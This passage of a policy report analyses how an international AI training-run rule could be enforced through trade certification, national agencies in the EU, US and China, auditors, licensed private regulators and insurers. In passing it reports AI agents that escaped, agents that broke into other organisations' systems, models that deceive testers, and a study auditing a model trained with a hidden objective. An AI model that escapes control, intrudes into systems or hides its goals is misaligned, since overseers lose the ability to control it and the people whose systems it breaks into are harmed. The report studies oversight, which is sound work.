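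The most serious known breach of the agreement occurred in a member country. After 2012, scientists noticed that levels of the chemical CFC-11 were falling more slowly than expected. Using measurements from South Korea and Japan, they traced at least 40 percent of the extra emissions to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down, and emissions had dropped sharply by 2019. The ban on trade with non-members could not have helped, because China was a member. Scientists were able to detect the breach because anyone could sample the air without China's permission. A data centre's heat and power use may be visible from outside, but they do not show whether a regulator has accepted the safety case.

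Trager and colleagues cite a broader study, *International Treaties Have Mostly Failed to Produce Their Intended Effects* (Hoffman and colleagues, 2022), as evidence that trade measures work. The study found that trade and finance treaties were the main exceptions to this failure. But a treaty about trade is different from a safety treaty that uses trade restrictions as a punishment. The Montreal Protocol is better evidence for certification, even though it is only one case.

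### Starting before there is a treaty

All of these systems have some features of what the political economist Elinor Ostrom called polycentric governance, in which many centres of authority make their own decisions under shared rules and none is in charge of all the others.

Ostrom and her colleagues compared American police departments in the 1970s. In *Beyond Markets and States* (2010), she recalls that small and medium-sized departments were usually better at patrolling and answering calls, while crime laboratories and training worked better on a larger scale. If AI regulation were divided the same way, national regulators would review safety cases and stop training runs, while several countries would share the cost of developing tests.

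Elinor Ostrom studied fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that their users had managed for generations without a central authority. In the systems that lasted, users usually monitored one another, punished first offences lightly and repeated offences more heavily, and had cheap ways to settle disputes. *A Polycentric Approach for Coping with Climate Change* (2009) argues that cities, regions and countries should not wait for a global treaty before acting, because early efforts can build trust and show what works.

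Her evidence supports experimenting with different ways to regulate developers, but it is less reassuring about a weakest-link rule. If villagers overfish a lake, most of the damage is local and their neighbours can learn from it. A light punishment for a first offence would offer little protection if that offence could endanger everyone.

In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) finds that organisations in nuclear safety, pandemic planning and power grid protection coordinate by promising in advance to notify one another, using compatible procedures and keeping permanent places to meet. He thinks transparency may be enough to improve coordination on AI substantially, even without a legal commitment. If so, governments could make their national procedures compatible now and negotiate a global treaty later.

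He proposes that a public authority keep a register in which developers, cloud companies and government agencies state in advance how they would respond to particular events. The authority might share these plans only with the parties involved. Some of those parties might also put up money they would lose if they failed to act. Under the example rule, Britain might declare that it would block a developer's products within two weeks of learning about an unapproved run. Canada could then see whether its own plan left a gap, such as a cloud service the developer could still use.

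But Mengesha is mainly concerned with what happens after prevention fails. He also says strong institutions that could verify promises would be better, if they existed. He cites experiments in which players had to contribute enough money to avoid a shared disaster. When they did not know how much was enough, cooperation collapsed, even among players who wanted to cooperate. Governments that disagree about which training runs are dangerous could have the same problem.

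Some governments have begun to make their procedures compatible. In October 2026 Britain and Canada agreed to develop AI security standards that each could recognise, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*. The Atlantic Council's *Want AI you can trust?* argues for a network of national institutes with no single authority in charge, like the internet. In November, companies including OpenAI and Anthropic signed a call from Paris that commits developers to plan ways of interrupting their models. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that the French announcement gave no timetable or sanctions, and Japan's prime minister stressed that countries could monitor models in different ways.

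A separate group of countries has begun to cooperate on trade. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) describes a declaration in which the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates promised to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology. The framework focuses on supply chains rather than safety standards for training. Such a group could add a certificate later, but China has already objected to closed, exclusive groupings of this kind.

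### A country that profits as a haven

Certification should work best against a small country that tries to attract developers with lax rules. The developer in the earlier example has a turnover of $70 billion and would gain $2 billion from breaking the rule. If it made 80 percent of its sales in certified countries, at a 25 percent profit margin, being shut out of them would cost it $14 billion a year. Moving to a haven would be worthwhile only if it thought the chance of being shut out for a year was less than about one in seven.

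The FATF has had considerable success with places like this. It put 23 countries and territories on an early version of its blacklist in 2000 and 2001, and all had left it by the end of 2006. One was Nauru, a Pacific island state that had licensed about 400 banks with no real presence there. It abolished them and left the list in 2005.

Some developers would not care about losing customers. A criminal group might want a model for its own use, and a wealthy state might pay a developer enough to make up for the lost sales. A developer could also release the model's weights for free, and a trade ban would then achieve very little.

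A company can use a haven without moving there by renting chips over the internet. In November 2026 the United States tightened its export controls to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. A certificate would have to close the same gap in the safety rule by making each country responsible both for the data centres on its territory and for what its companies train abroad. Otherwise the host country and the developer's government could each claim that the other was responsible.

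### A government that cheats for its own project

Trager and colleagues leave out AI that a state builds for its military or intelligence services, because they expect agreement on it to be slower and harder to reach. A government could therefore regulate its companies strictly and keep its certificate while its defence ministry ran an unreviewed project of 10^26 operations. ICAO's founding treaty similarly does not apply to military, customs or police aircraft.

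National laws would often allow this. The EU's AI Act excludes systems meant exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and Schwab and colleagues found similar exemptions across the jurisdictions they mapped. A company with a defence contract might be able to do the same work in its own data centre.

Scholefield and colleagues would ideally close this gap by covering military models, but then the government responsible for stopping the run would also be the one that wanted it. Other members could refuse to trade with that government if they found out about the run. But as the earlier two-country example suggests, a trade ban would probably be too weak to deter a great power that doubted the danger.

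Certifiers could make cheating harder by requiring all large data centres, including military ones, to let inspectors measure their power use and network traffic. A country could still refuse, and the others would then have to decide whether they could manage without its trade.

### A great power too important to exclude

The FAA could restrict Mexican airlines with little disruption to American travellers, but countries that excluded the United States or China from the AI trade would hurt themselves. If Europe refused American models, its companies would lose most of the leading systems, much as they lost two for 18 days in June 2026. China could retaliate in other markets. After the United States raised tariffs in 2025, China restricted rare earth exports, which cut supplies to the United States and other countries, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.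 Analysts told CNA that Beijing was prepared to respond to further American restrictions with its own.

The existing systems have had trouble with powerful countries too. A 2016 FATF evaluation gave the United States the lowest rating for transparency about who owns its companies, yet the FATF did not put it on the grey list. The FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023 after the invasion of Ukraine, but as of 2025 it had not put Russia on either list, despite Ukraine's repeated requests. The FATF decides by consensus, so although a single objector cannot block a listing, a few determined allies of a country can. ICAO did issue a public safety warning about Russia in 2022, after Russia put leased foreign aircraft on its own register without their home countries' consent, but Russian airlines kept flying them.

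Countries with large markets can use certification to enforce a rule on countries with smaller ones, but it gives them much less power over each other. The United States and China would join only if each wanted the rule or was willing to accept it if the other did.

McBride and Thierer (2025) argue in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties* that the United States should refuse such treaties. They say it would give up the most by accepting limits because it leads in AI, and they expect rivals to catch up while the limits hold it back. They also think that countries cheat when their security is at stake, and that no government would give inspectors the access they would need to models, data and code. President Trump made a similar argument in September 2026, saying, according to CBS News, that the United States is "not going to be putting on brakes", that it leads China by at least a year, and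 that he has no wish to "open it up".

Certification partly answers the worry about access, because only American officials would see an American developer's safety case. It would not necessarily reduce the United States' lead either. Suppose the United States was 12 months ahead and each review delayed a new model by three months. If both countries complied, the United States would still be 12 months ahead. If only the United States complied, its lead would shrink to nine months after one model and disappear after four. The objection about losing the lead is strong if only one side obeys the rule, but much weaker if each government can check that the other has stopped unapproved runs.

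McBride and Thierer also thought fears about AI were exaggerated, but they wrote in January 2025, before OpenAI's agents escaped. A government that takes the danger more seriously would accept a larger risk to its lead. The United States and China have at least started to discuss how to warn each other about safety problems and share ways of testing advanced systems, VOA reports. In mid-November 2026, their planned system for reporting serious incidents was not yet working, and senior officials were still relying mostly on direct contact.

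## How can power be divided among agencies within a country or union?

A government that accepted the example rule would have to decide which of its agencies reviewed safety cases, looked for unapproved runs and cut the power. Most proposals for international rules leave these jobs to national governments, so a treaty could fail because one overworked agency didn't do its job. The European Union has put the most capable models under one central regulator, the United States leaves most of the work to its states, and China divides authority among several ministries.

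### One regulator for models in the European Union

The AI Act treats general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, separately from the systems that companies build with them. These systems are products such as chatbots or programs that rank job applicants.

Only the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, supervises the models. Since 2 August 2026, it has had the power to request information, obtain access to a model to test it, order the provider to reduce a risk, and impose a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). Under Article 93 of the *EU AI Act*, it can also have a model restricted, withdrawn from the market or recalled.

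National authorities supervise most of the systems. If a German company built a recruitment program on an OpenAI model, a German authority would supervise the program and the AI Office would supervise the model. If OpenAI sold its own recruitment program, the AI Office would supervise both. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, extended the Office's supervision to systems whose model comes from another company in the same corporate group and systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine. Even when one company builds both the model and the system, national authorities still supervise some systems, such as those for critical infrastructure and the courts.

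A national authority that suspects a breach in a system the Office oversees cannot punish the breach, but it can ask the Office to investigate. The Office then has up to four months to say whether it will and, if not, why. The example run would take a little over three months, so it could finish before the Office has to reply.

The Office's inspectors can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records and seal rooms, but if the company obstructs them, they have to rely on the national authority and the local police. Where national law requires a judge's permission, the judge may check that the search is not arbitrary or excessive, but only the Court of Justice of the European Union can rule on whether the Office's decision was lawful. The Office can also charge a company up to 5 percent of its average daily turnover for each day it refuses to cooperate. For the developer in the earlier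 example, with a yearly turnover of $70 billion, the maximum would be about $9.6 million a day, or roughly $900 million over the length of the run.

These inspections and daily penalties apply to systems rather than models, and the inspectors cannot go beyond the EU's borders. If a developer trained a model in Texas, the Office could threaten its European sales but could not send anyone to the data centre. The Act also generally exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, so it has no equivalent of the example rule's approval before training.

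The Commission first used its powers over models in late August, when it sent out requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Some requests covered safety, security and outside testing. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data.

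In October the Commission's digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, the requests concerned incidents in which the companies' AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems. The companies had volunteered documents, but the Office found them insufficient. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, and its exemption for testing is one difficulty. A request is also only a preliminary step, and the Commission would find it much harder to withdraw a model that thousands of European companies used.

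### Why the EU did not leave models to its members

*Recital 162*, part of the EU AI Act's explanatory text, justifies the European Commission's role as a way to make the best use of central expertise. In 2023, the presidency of the Council of the EU argued that rules for general-purpose models would need more centralised oversight than rules for other AI systems. Centralised oversight makes sense when only a few companies build the most capable models and few people know how to test them, because 27 national regulators would otherwise have to compete for the same specialists.

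The EU had also seen complaints go unresolved when it relied on a single national authority. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, the authority in the country where a company has its main European base leads any cross-border investigation. Many large American technology companies have theirs in Ireland, partly for tax reasons. ITPro's *Irish data regulator fails to resolve 98% of big tech GDPR cases* reported that 21 percent of all complaints referred between authorities went to Ireland. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, found in 2021 that 98 percent of those complaints remained unresolved, according to The Irish Times.

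The Irish authority has been far more active since then. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, puts its total GDPR fines at €4.5 billion, though the system was slow to produce them. Companies might fear a fine that arrives after several years, but such a fine would be useless for stopping a training run.

To speed up cross-border GDPR enforcement, the EU has adopted common procedures that became law in January 2026 but will not apply until April 2027 (McCann FitzGerald, *New Regulation to Streamline Cross-Border GDPR Enforcement*). Brito Bastos and Pałka (2023), in *Is Centralised General Data Protection Regulation Enforcement a Constitutional Necessity?*, wanted to go further and create a central authority for cases that concern the whole of Europe, which is roughly what the AI Act does for models.

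It is hard to tell how much of the Irish backlog came from too many cases and how much from reluctance to punish companies that brought jobs and taxes. Centralisation mostly helps with reluctance, because an overloaded office in Brussels would be no faster than one in Dublin. A report by the think tank Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, found the AI Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

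The Commission might be reluctant to act on a dangerous model, for example because the United States had threatened to raise tariffs. If it refused, no national authority could use the Commission's powers instead. The Commission is therefore both the smallest group that can act and the smallest group that can block action, roughly the position the Irish authority held under the GDPR.

### State laws in the United States

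The United States has no federal statute on frontier models, so the main legal duties on their developers come from the states. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, usually within 15 days. The attorney general enforces the law and can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

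New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois's SB 315 also relies on the state's attorney general and adds a requirement for outside audits.

None of the three laws requires a developer to get permission before training a model, and their fines would be far too small to enforce the example rule. Even if a $1 million fine were certain, it would be only one two-thousandth of a developer's potential $2 billion gain. The laws are more useful for gathering information, because they entitle officials to hear about dangers that a company might prefer to keep quiet.

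One advantage they have over the European arrangement is that each attorney general can sue without the agreement of the other two, so the other states could still sue a developer that has political allies in one state's government.

Congress could take this power away through pre-emption, by passing a federal law that overrides state laws on the same subject, but it has not done so. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). President Trump then ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement that some of them conflict with federal rules. None of these measures is a statute, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President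 or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

The federal government can still put pressure on states without one. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the Utah Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill covering developers that trained models using more than 10^26 operations. The bill had passed a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports. The letter may not have been the only reason, but the White House's opinion probably mattered, because the bill's author was a Republican in a state that Republicans control.

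The leading federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would apply at the same threshold of 10^26 operations. As introduced in July, it would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers concerning risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Democrats then won both houses of Congress in November, and the bill's Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, published an outline that would let stricter state laws stand. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that she may go ahead without her Republican co-author. The president could veto the revised bill, and the Democrats' 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats are well short of the two-thirds majorities needed to override him. State laws will therefore probably remain the main source of binding duties for some time.

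The federal government's testing centre, CAISSI, is part of the Department of Commerce and cannot forbid a model or force a developer to submit one. Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, put its budget at $15 million a year, compared with nearly $90 million for Britain's AI Security Institute, although American developers released 59 notable models in 2025 and British developers released one. They also say that no federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. The "Super Intelligence Force" that President Trump set up in October is working on ways to report incidents, but it is not a regulator either.

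The June 2026 order to Anthropic showed that the government can take a model out of use in an emergency, but officials have no reliable way to learn that an emergency is happening.

### Several ministries in China

China's government has broad authority over its technology companies. Lee and Hedlin name four of the bodies that share oversight of AI: the Cyberspace Administration, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, the National Development and Reform Commission, and the Ministry of Science and Technology. None is a specialised centre for AI safety. Some agencies lack technical skill, and many of the people who have it work at private research institutes, which cannot demand access to a company's best models or force the company to make changes.

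Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, told The Indian Express that China's binding rules on generative AI apply when a company offers a service to the public. Regulators can then inspect the training data and the algorithms. Newer official guidance covers the dangers that worry safety researchers most, such as models that deceive their testers or escape from a test environment, and calls for developers to check safety during training. But it is not binding, and no outside evaluator has a right to stay in a laboratory during training. A company that trained a model purely for its own use, or that only published the weights, might fall outside the binding rules.

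All these agencies answer to the leadership of the Communist Party, so they count as one independent actor once the leadership decides. Until then, any of them may be able to delay action by disagreeing with the others. Officials from the Cyberspace Administration and the National Development and Reform Commission have already visited Chinese laboratories to discuss restricting the release of the most advanced models.

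Treaties that assume an independent regulator would be hard to apply in China. *A Narrow Path*, a plan from the campaign group ControlAI, would have national regulators, free from political interference, stop dangerous training runs. A Chinese regulator would have trouble stopping a run that the Party wanted to continue. Chinese agencies often enforce rules in campaigns, strictly while the leadership is paying attention and loosely afterwards. Local officials may also protect a successful laboratory, because their careers depend on growth. During the campaign against air pollution that began in 2013, officials in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors to protect their factories. This changed when the central government sent its own inspection teams.

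China's civil nuclear industry suggests that a treaty might work even if regulators are not independent. The industry's regulators also belong to ministries under Party control, but they have become technically competent and work alongside IAEA inspectors. Most accounts describe the result as a success. An AI treaty could likewise call for competent Chinese regulators and results that outsiders could check, such as measurements of a data centre's power use.

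The comparison is only partly encouraging. As a recognised nuclear power, China chooses which sites to open to the IAEA. Its government also wants safe reactors, since an accident would kill Chinese citizens and set back an industry it is trying to expand. The nuclear record is good evidence that a regulator without independence can enforce a rule its government supports, but it provides very little evidence about whether that regulator could enforce a rule against a training run the government wants to finish before the Americans do. An American regulator might face the same pressure.

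The table shows who could act in each place under the laws of December 2026.

| Function | European Union | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the rule | EU lawmakers and the Commission | State legislatures | Several ministries, under Party leadership |
| Monitoring | The AI Office for models, national authorities for most systems | State offices that receive reports, and voluntary federal tests | The Cyberspace Administration and other ministries |
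| Finding a breach | The same authorities | Courts, when an attorney general sues | The same ministries |
| Punishing | The Commission for models, national authorities for most systems | Courts, at an attorney general's request | The same ministries |
| Physically stopping | The host state's police | No routine power, though the federal government has given an emergency order | The police or the ministries, if the leadership agrees |
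| Hearing appeals | The EU's Court of Justice for the Commission's decisions | State and federal courts | Courts under Party leadership |

### What a second agency adds

The EU divided supervision of AI systems between itself and the member states partly to avoid giving two agencies the same job, according to the part of the AI Act reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 161*. But some overlap can be useful, because one agency may notice what another has missed.

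Suppose that an agency catches 60 percent of breaches. If a second agency independently catches 60 percent, both will miss only 0.4 × 0.4 = 16 percent, so together they catch 84 percent. A third independent agency would raise the figure to about 94 percent and a fourth to about 97 percent. Deterring the developer in the earlier example required at least a 95 percent chance of punishment, so a government would need four such agencies even if prosecutors won every case.

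But if both agencies rely on the same report from the developer, the second will miss everything the first misses, and the pair will still catch only 60 percent. If they share evidence in half of all cases and work independently in the rest, they will catch 72 percent. China's central inspectors made a difference because they did not rely on the local officials' figures. The Commission also seems to want its own evidence. According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), it is building secure test environments to examine advanced models itself rather than rely on what providers tell it.

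Dividing one job into steps for different agencies has the opposite effect. If one agency has to find a breach and another has to act on it, and each does its part 60 percent of the time, only 36 percent of breaches lead to action. China has this problem when one agency has the experts and another has the authority to inspect. The country might add several regulators and still catch fewer breaches than a single competent one would.

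Unlike overlapping detection, overlapping punishment adds the same amount to the expected fine even if both agencies read the same report. If two agencies could each impose the maximum European fine of $2.1 billion on the developer, and each had a 60 percent chance of doing so, the expected total would be about $2.5 billion, which is more than the gain. But legal systems usually limit double punishment. Under the European Parliament and Council's amendments, for example, authorities that share responsibility for online platforms are to consider earlier fines for the same conduct, so that the total stays proportionate.

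More agencies also make more false accusations. If two independent agencies each wrongly accused 5 percent of the developers that had obeyed the rule, together they would accuse almost 10 percent of them.

### What overlap costs

The most obvious cost is a second set of salaries and paperwork. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents technology companies, estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Most of this is extra tax revenue that the association, using its own assumptions, expects from faster adoption of AI. The estimate also covers every kind of AI law. A safety rule for training runs above 10^26 operations would affect only a few very rich companies, which could easily afford to deal with two regulators.

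A shortage of experts is a more serious objection. If a government has only a hundred people who can judge a safety case, dividing them between two agencies could leave neither with enough to do the job. The second agency would add much less than calculated. That agency would probably do better to look for evidence that takes different skills to assess, such as electricity records, chip sales or tips from employees.

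Two agencies can also give a company conflicting orders. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports the same trade association's complaint that some online safety laws require companies to check users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do it. Similarly, one agency might order an AI developer to delete an unapproved model while another orders the developer to keep it as evidence.

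Trahan's proposal to let the stricter state law survive would settle some of these conflicts, but not that one, because neither order is clearly stricter. A government could deal with it by deciding beforehand which agency's order takes priority until a court hears the case.

Blame-shifting could do the most damage, because it can remove the whole benefit of overlap. An agency that knows another is watching may put less effort into inspections, and after a missed breach each can say it thought the other was responsible. If this reduced each agency's catch rate from 60 percent to below about 37 percent, the two together would catch fewer breaches than one agency working alone at 60 percent. Nobody knows how large the effect would be for AI regulators.

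A government can make it harder for an agency to do nothing. The EU obliges the AI Office to give reasons when it declines to act on a national authority's request. The four-month limit is too long for a training run, but the same duty with a one-week limit could help to enforce the example rule.

Overlap between agencies helps mostly in finding breaches, while conflicting orders and shortages of experts mostly affect decisions about safety cases. A government could therefore let several agencies search for unapproved runs, each with its own evidence, and have one agency accept or reject safety cases by a fixed date. It would also have to let another agency step in if that date passed without a decision. Otherwise, a backlog like the one in Dublin could let an unapproved run continue to completion.

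## What can private bodies enforce?

A government that is short of experts could hand some enforcement to private organisations, which can often pay specialists more than a public agency can. Auditors, licensed private regulators, insurers and evaluators who work inside AI companies could help enforce the example rule. But none of them can send police to a data centre, and the developer they oversee is usually also their customer. How much they can enforce depends on what they can see, what they can refuse, who pays them and which public authority acts when they object.

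### Auditors

An auditor examines a company's records and systems and reports whether they meet a standard. It can withhold a favourable report, but this has little effect unless a law, a customer or a lender requires one.

Illinois was the first US state to require frontier developers to hire independent auditors, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). From 1 January 2028, the duty applies each year to developers that earned more than $500 million the year before. The auditor checks compliance with the law's rules on "frontier AI frameworks", which are developers' published plans for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks (DLA Piper, 2026). The law also has rules on auditors' access and on publishing the results (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026).

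An auditor with this job mostly checks whether a developer keeps its own promises. If a developer's plan allowed it to start a run of 10^26 operations without outside approval, the auditor could truthfully report that the developer had followed its plan. The run could also begin and end between two annual audits. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), only the state's attorney general can punish a violation the auditor finds, with a fine of at most $1 million for a first offence.

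California has done almost the reverse, regulating AI auditors without making developers hire them. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills, AB 1405 and SB 813, on 9 September 2026. Under the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), nobody may sell or conduct an audit of compliance with the state's AI laws from 2029 without joining a public register. Auditors may not examine their own work, or assign anyone who was responsible for the same work at the company in the past 12 months. They must disclose what they could not examine and keep their evidence for ten years. The state can remove an auditor that breaks the rules, after giving it a chance to correct the problem or contest the decision.

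The legislature weakened one of these safeguards before passing the bill. An earlier draft would have barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after an audit, but the final law bars individual auditors from seeking or accepting one only while they are working on the audit. An auditor could therefore write a generous report and apply for a job at the company as soon as the audit ends. The law also requires the auditor to give its report to the company but not to the state, so if the auditor found an unapproved training run, the company responsible would hear about it first.

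### When the audited company pays

In both states the developer can choose and pay its auditor. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested what happens when the audited company can do neither. The Indian state of Gujarat required factories with high pollution potential to hire an auditor every year. The auditor measured the factory's emissions and reported them to the state's pollution regulator, which could close the factory.

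The researchers worked with the regulator on a two-year trial in 473 factories. They randomly chose 233 for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. Under the new system, they assigned auditors to factories at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Engineers repeated some measurements to catch false reports. In the second year, accurate auditors earned more.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, which are fine specks of soot and dust. Independent measurements showed that 59 percent did. Auditors in the new system were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the limit. Some auditors worked under both systems and were more honest under the new one, so better auditors alone do not explain the improvement. The factories also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard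 deviations. Most of the cuts came from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from the regulator.

The trial is strong evidence that private auditors can report truthfully if somebody else chooses, pays and checks them. But the researchers made these changes together, so the results do not show how much random assignment or central payment would achieve alone. The engineers could also check a chimney reading by taking another. Inspectors could recheck a count of chips or operations in much the same way, but nobody has an instrument that measures whether a safety case is sound.

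Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit-rating agencies made judgements more like those of a safety-case reviewer. They estimated how likely a bond was to lose money, and since the 1970s the banks and companies that issued bonds had paid for most ratings. American regulators had written ratings into their rules, so a high rating allowed cautious investors such as pension funds to buy a bond. A bank could ask several agencies for preliminary opinions on its mortgage bonds and then hire the one that gave the most favourable.

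The US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2011) found that Moody's gave its top rating, triple-A, to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007. Moody's later downgraded 83 percent of the mortgage securities it had rated triple-A in 2006. The rating agencies had a financial reason to give high ratings, but they also relied on models that badly underestimated the chance of a nationwide fall in house prices. Assigning agencies at random would not have corrected this error, because they all made it.

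Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment of auditors in 2015. In the United States, the Senate voted in 2010 to have a board assign credit rating agencies to complex securities, but Congress replaced the plan with a study, and issuers still choose and pay the agencies. So the evidence for changing who pays is good, but the industries that would lose their choice of auditor can be strong enough to prevent the change.

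### Licensed private regulators

In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2023) propose giving private bodies much more power than an auditor has. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar, and Jack Clark works at Anthropic, which would have to obey the regulators they propose. They first set out the idea in a December 2019 preprint, *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020).

Under their plan, a government decides what result it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. Private regulators apply for licences by showing that their methods can achieve it. Every company in the industry has to hire one of these regulators, but it can choose which one and switch later. The private regulator writes detailed requirements, monitors the company and can fine it, with powers that come partly from their contract and partly from the government. The government audits the private regulators,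 and one that fails to produce the required result can lose its licence.

Hadfield and Clark propose a regulatory market in which private regulators compete on cost and efficiency. The government would set the result they all have to achieve, to keep them from competing on leniency. They think legislatures are too slow to turn broad goals into technical tests. Industry standards bodies have more expertise, but nobody elected them to decide how much risk the public should bear. A regulatory market would leave that decision with the government and give companies a commercial reason to invent better tests.

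The plan could also work across borders. A private regulator might hold licences in the United States, Britain and Japan, and those governments could agree to recognise one another's standards. A developer would then submit its safety case once, to that regulator, and the governments would not need to found an international agency.

For the example rule, the government cannot easily measure the result it wants. It can count car crashes every month, but an AI catastrophe might happen once or never. A private regulator that accepted every safety case it received could have a perfect record until the first disaster.

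A government could instead test private regulators with problems whose answers it already knew. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tried something similar in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data succeeded. The fourth could only send the model questions, and it failed. One planted flaw is weak evidence of how well the teams would find flaws that nobody had planted, but the exercise suggests that a licence should include the right to examine a model's weights and training data.

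The freedom to switch regulators also lets developers shop for approval, as banks did for ratings. Suppose five private regulators each have an 80 percent chance of rejecting a flawed safety case, and their mistakes are independent. A developer that can apply to only one has a 20 percent chance of approval. If it can keep applying until one accepts, its chance rises to 67 percent, because only rejection by all five would stop it. A government could make one regulator's refusal binding on the other four, or assign regulators to developers at random, but random assignment would remove much of the competition that Hadfield and Clark are counting on.

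*Both eyes open* (2023), which models such a market mathematically, warns that governments could also reward private regulators in the wrong way. If regulators earn a bonus only for catching unsafe behaviour, companies will adjust to how closely they are being watched, and the regulators will have little reason to invest in better tests. The paper recommends paying regulators by default and withholding the money when they miss something they should have found. Its model assumes a government powerful enough to make every company hire a regulator before deploying advanced AI, so the market could not replace a weak state.

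### What California kept of the idea

The first version of SB 813 came fairly close to a regulatory market. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the attorney general would have designated private organisations, for renewable three-year terms, to certify AI models and withdraw certification from any that no longer met the organisations' requirements. If somebody sued over harm from a certified model, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff proved otherwise. An analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee adds that the attorney general could not have modified the organisations' plans, and that each applicant would have audited its own independence from industry.

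According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, a later draft replaced the attorney general with a state commission that would have set minimum and advanced safety standards. The legislature eventually dropped the commission, the certificates and the legal presumption.

The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to decide which auditors qualify as "independent verification organizations". They must show expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems, and the agency must have a procedure for suspending them over conflicts of interest, incompetence or poor security. Developers may pay them market rates if the payment does not depend on their findings. But the law expressly allows developers to build or operate an AI system without hiring one. A court may consider an audit as evidence, but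 the audit does not decide the case.

| | Regulatory market | California's two laws | Illinois's law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the developer have to hire a private body? | Yes | No | Yes, every year from 2028 |
| What does that body check? | Whether the developer achieves the government's chosen result | Risks, or compliance with state law | Whether the developer has an adequate published plan and follows it |
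| Who chooses and pays it? | The developer, from a licensed list | The developer | The developer |
| What can it do if it objects? | Impose requirements and fines | Give an unfavourable report | Give an unfavourable report |

A state that combined California's rules for auditors with Illinois's duty to hire them would have two important parts of a regulatory market. It would still lack a private body whose refusal makes it illegal to start training, which is the part that matters most for the example rule.

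### Insurers

An insurer has a better reason than an auditor to be strict, because it has to pay if it underestimates the danger. It can demand documents and inspections before it sells a policy, and can raise the price or refuse cover. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in Connecticut in 1866, sent engineers to examine the boilers it insured because it lost money when one exploded. The developer still pays the insurer, but a disaster would cost the insurer far more than the premium.

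Insurance can enforce a safety rule only if courts would make the developer pay for the harm, since otherwise the developer has no liability to insure. Even then, the insurer loses no more than the policy's limit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a training run has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, and the developer buys $10 billion of cover. The expected damage is $1 billion, but the insurer's expected loss is only $10 million. The premium would reflect about 1 percent of the expected damage, and a developer could easily afford it. The premium would not reflect the risk of a catastrophe that left no courts to hear claims.

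American nuclear law combines private insurance with public control. Reactor operators must buy about $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, all the operators share the bill up to a total of about $16 billion, and the law caps their liability at that amount. Insurers inspect the plants, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a government agency, decides whether a reactor may run.

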